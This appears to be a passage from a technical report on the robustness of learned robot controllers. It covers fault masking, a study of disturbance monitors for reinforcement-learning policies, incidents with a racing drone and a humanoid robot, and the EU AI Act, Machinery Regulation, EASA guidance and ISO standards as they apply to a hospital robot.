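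A policy that couldn't compensate would have slowed down on the ramp from the start, and someone would probably have called a technician. When a controller's compensation hides a fault, engineers call it fault masking. The problem predates learned controllers. In February 1985, an engine on the right wing of China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747, lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot held the aircraft level by steering against the uneven thrust while the speed fell. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and dropped about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control.

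In both cases the fault showed in the controller's effort and not in the result. A monitor that compared commanded force with wheel speed could raise an alarm when the ramp needed 90 per cent of the maximum force. That would happen after about 22 weeks, leaving 18 weeks for a repair.

In *The Informational Cost of Agency* (March 2026), Hafez, Reid and Nazeri tested whether monitors of this general kind detect more disturbances than tracking the reward does. They trained 21 policies to control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They let each policy run normally for 14 episodes, then introduced one of eight mild disturbances for the remaining 36. The disturbances were motor noise of 1 to 4 per cent, sensor noise of 1 or 3 per cent, force impulses of 5 or 10 newtons to the torso, and gravity 10 per cent stronger than normal.

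The monitor records each observation, the action that followed and the next observation, and estimates how well these predict one another. It calculates four related quantities over windows of 300 steps and reports a disturbance if any of them moves more than three standard deviations from its normal average. It doesn't need access to the policy or its reward.

| Signal | Disturbances detected | Median delay (windows) |
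|---|---|---|
| All four quantities together | 89.3% | 42 |
| Each quantity alone | 69 to 73% | 67 to 75 |
| Reward | 44.0% | 184 |

A new window started every 50 steps, so the median delays were about 2,100 steps for the combined monitor and 9,200 for the reward. Hafez and colleagues describe cases of what they call "silent degradation", in which the policy partly compensated for sensor noise, so the reward hardly changed while the monitor's quantities did.

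The detection rates are probably too high, because the study had no separate test for false alarms. If a quantity followed a normal distribution, about 0.27 per cent of undisturbed windows would cross the threshold by chance. The disturbed part of each run contained about 120 non-overlapping windows. A single quantity would therefore raise at least one false alarm in about 28 per cent of undisturbed runs of that length, and four independent quantities would do so in about 73 per cent. The four quantities are related, so the combined monitor's true figure should be lower, but some of the detections counted in its 89.3 per cent rate may still be due to chance.

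Comparing the reward with each of the monitor's quantities alone is fairer, because both had the same opportunity for false alarms. This comparison still favours the monitor by 25 to 29 percentage points, but the advantage depended on how the policy was trained. For policies trained with a maximum-entropy method, the disturbances affected the monitor's quantities considerably more than the reward. For those trained with PPO, they affected both about equally, so the monitor did better only by combining its four signals.

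This is good evidence that a policy's reward can stay normal after something has changed, but it does not fully test the idea of fault masking. The disturbances did not grow, the researchers did not compare robust policies with fragile ones, and HalfCheetah cannot fail suddenly when its margin runs out. A direct test would gradually weaken a motor under policies of different robustness and compare the time between the first reliable warning and the failure for each policy.

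### Two learned controllers in 2025

In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology, where Ferede and colleagues did their racing experiments, beat human champions at a race in Abu Dhabi. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning in simulation sent commands directly to the motors. Winning required environment robustness because the drone flew in real air, with real motors, at over 90 kilometres per hour. The result is strong evidence of nominal performance on hardware but little evidence of safety, since nobody stood on the course and a crash would have damaged only the drone.

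The second case, from July 2025, involved a Unitree H1, a humanoid larger than the G1. It belonged to REK, a company that stages robot fights. While the robot hung from a frame during a test, it began to thrash its arms and legs. The company's head, Cix Liv, blamed running a whole-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground.

If that explanation is right, the failure was one of environment robustness, and the policy had not trained for this kind of change. A standing robot can correct a tilt by pushing against the floor, but a hanging robot has nothing to push against, so the tilt remains and the policy may respond with ever larger movements. Training with random pushes and heavier loads would not have prepared it for this. A simple protection, such as keeping the policy switched off until the feet carry weight, would have worked better. Cutting the power is also much safer when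 the robot is already hanging, because a standing humanoid would fall.

### What European law asks for

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, which can be achieved through backup and fail-safe plans. They must also resist attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause a mistake.

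This covers both random and adversarial changes, but the article doesn't specify a perturbation set, size of change or measure. It also requires providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions, but not robustness levels. The Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. interpret both robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions of performance and find shortcomings in the provisions. A provider could satisfy that interpretation with evidence about return alone, which would not show whether a robot exceeds its speed limit.

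As of late 2026, Article 15 does not yet apply to high-risk systems, and it will probably never apply directly to the hospital robot. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2026) postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as employment and education, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also removed machinery from the products to which those rules apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

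The same law changed the definition of a safety component, and that definition decides whether many AI systems count as high-risk. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The preamble excludes systems intended solely for automation or convenience from the first part of the definition. A policy that steers a heavy robot among patients could still qualify under the second part, even though its purpose is to deliver medicines.

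The Machinery Regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces an older directive, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. Its text, published by EUR-Lex (2026), already contains several requirements that concern the hospital robot:

- Control systems must withstand intended and unintended outside influences, including foreseeable malicious attempts to cause danger.
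- Faults and errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations.
- Autonomous mobile machines must work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both, depending on the risk assessment.
- Where a supervisor watches such a machine remotely, the supervisor may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position and state.
- The emergency stop must work in every operating mode, and may not replace other safeguards.

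Most of these requirements apply to the whole machine, so a manufacturer can meet them with a filter, a bumper or a backup controller even if the policy is fragile. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez also think every real application must give people a way to intervene, though they don't think this alone makes a system safe.

Further rules cover machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. It must also record data about safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep this data for a year. It is not obvious from this wording whether a policy with frozen weights counts as self-evolving, since it learned its behaviour but no longer changes it.

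Trade unionists object to the new arrangement. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a worker, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that workers face uncertainty until 2028. EUROGIP in effect replies that lawmakers meant to reorganise the obligations, not abolish them, and that the Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements still apply in full.

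The existing requirements only partly cover the forklift example. If the brake counts as self-evolving, the manufacturer must make it possible to record the brake's decisions, but only to prove conformity when a national authority asks. The rule doesn't give the driver or the safety representative access to the records.

### Aviation guidance and international standards

If the hospital used a drone, aviation rules would apply instead. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) described the state of its work to a conference of aviation authorities in September. It asks for evidence that an AI system works safely within a declared operational domain, including robustness tests and controls on the training data. It suggests that authorities ask whether the tests cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how operators will notice declining performance after deployment.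 More evidence should be required as the risk grows and as people rely more on the system.

This guidance is more specific than Article 15, but much of it is still a proposal. EASA published detailed draft specifications in November 2025 and a new draft of its broader concept paper in June 2026. According to Unmanned Airspace, a news site, the November draft covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA plans to add reinforcement learning later. The draft therefore omits the method used to train most of the controllers discussed here. In supervised learning, a tester can compare a network's outputs with correct answers on a fixed dataset. The same test would reveal much less about a control policy, because the policy's mistakes change which states it encounters next.

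The standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on the robustness of neural networks. The first part, a 2021 technical report, surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways to assess robustness. The second, a 2023 standard, describes how to use formal methods, which prove that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a stated set. The standard can help engineers verify a single component, such as a network that detects people in a scan. But a proof about single outputs does not cover a whole delivery, because a certified action can still lead to a dangerous state.

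Following an ISO standard also doesn't automatically satisfy EU law, because a manufacturer gains a legal presumption of conformity only from standards that the EU has formally referenced. EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that no such standards yet existed for AI under the Machinery Regulation. Until they do, manufacturers may use standards referenced under the AI Act, but delays in preparing those standards were one reason for postponing the Act's high-risk rules. For now, the hospital and its supplier have to choose the perturbation sets, measures and numbers of trials themselves and defend those choices in their risk assessment.
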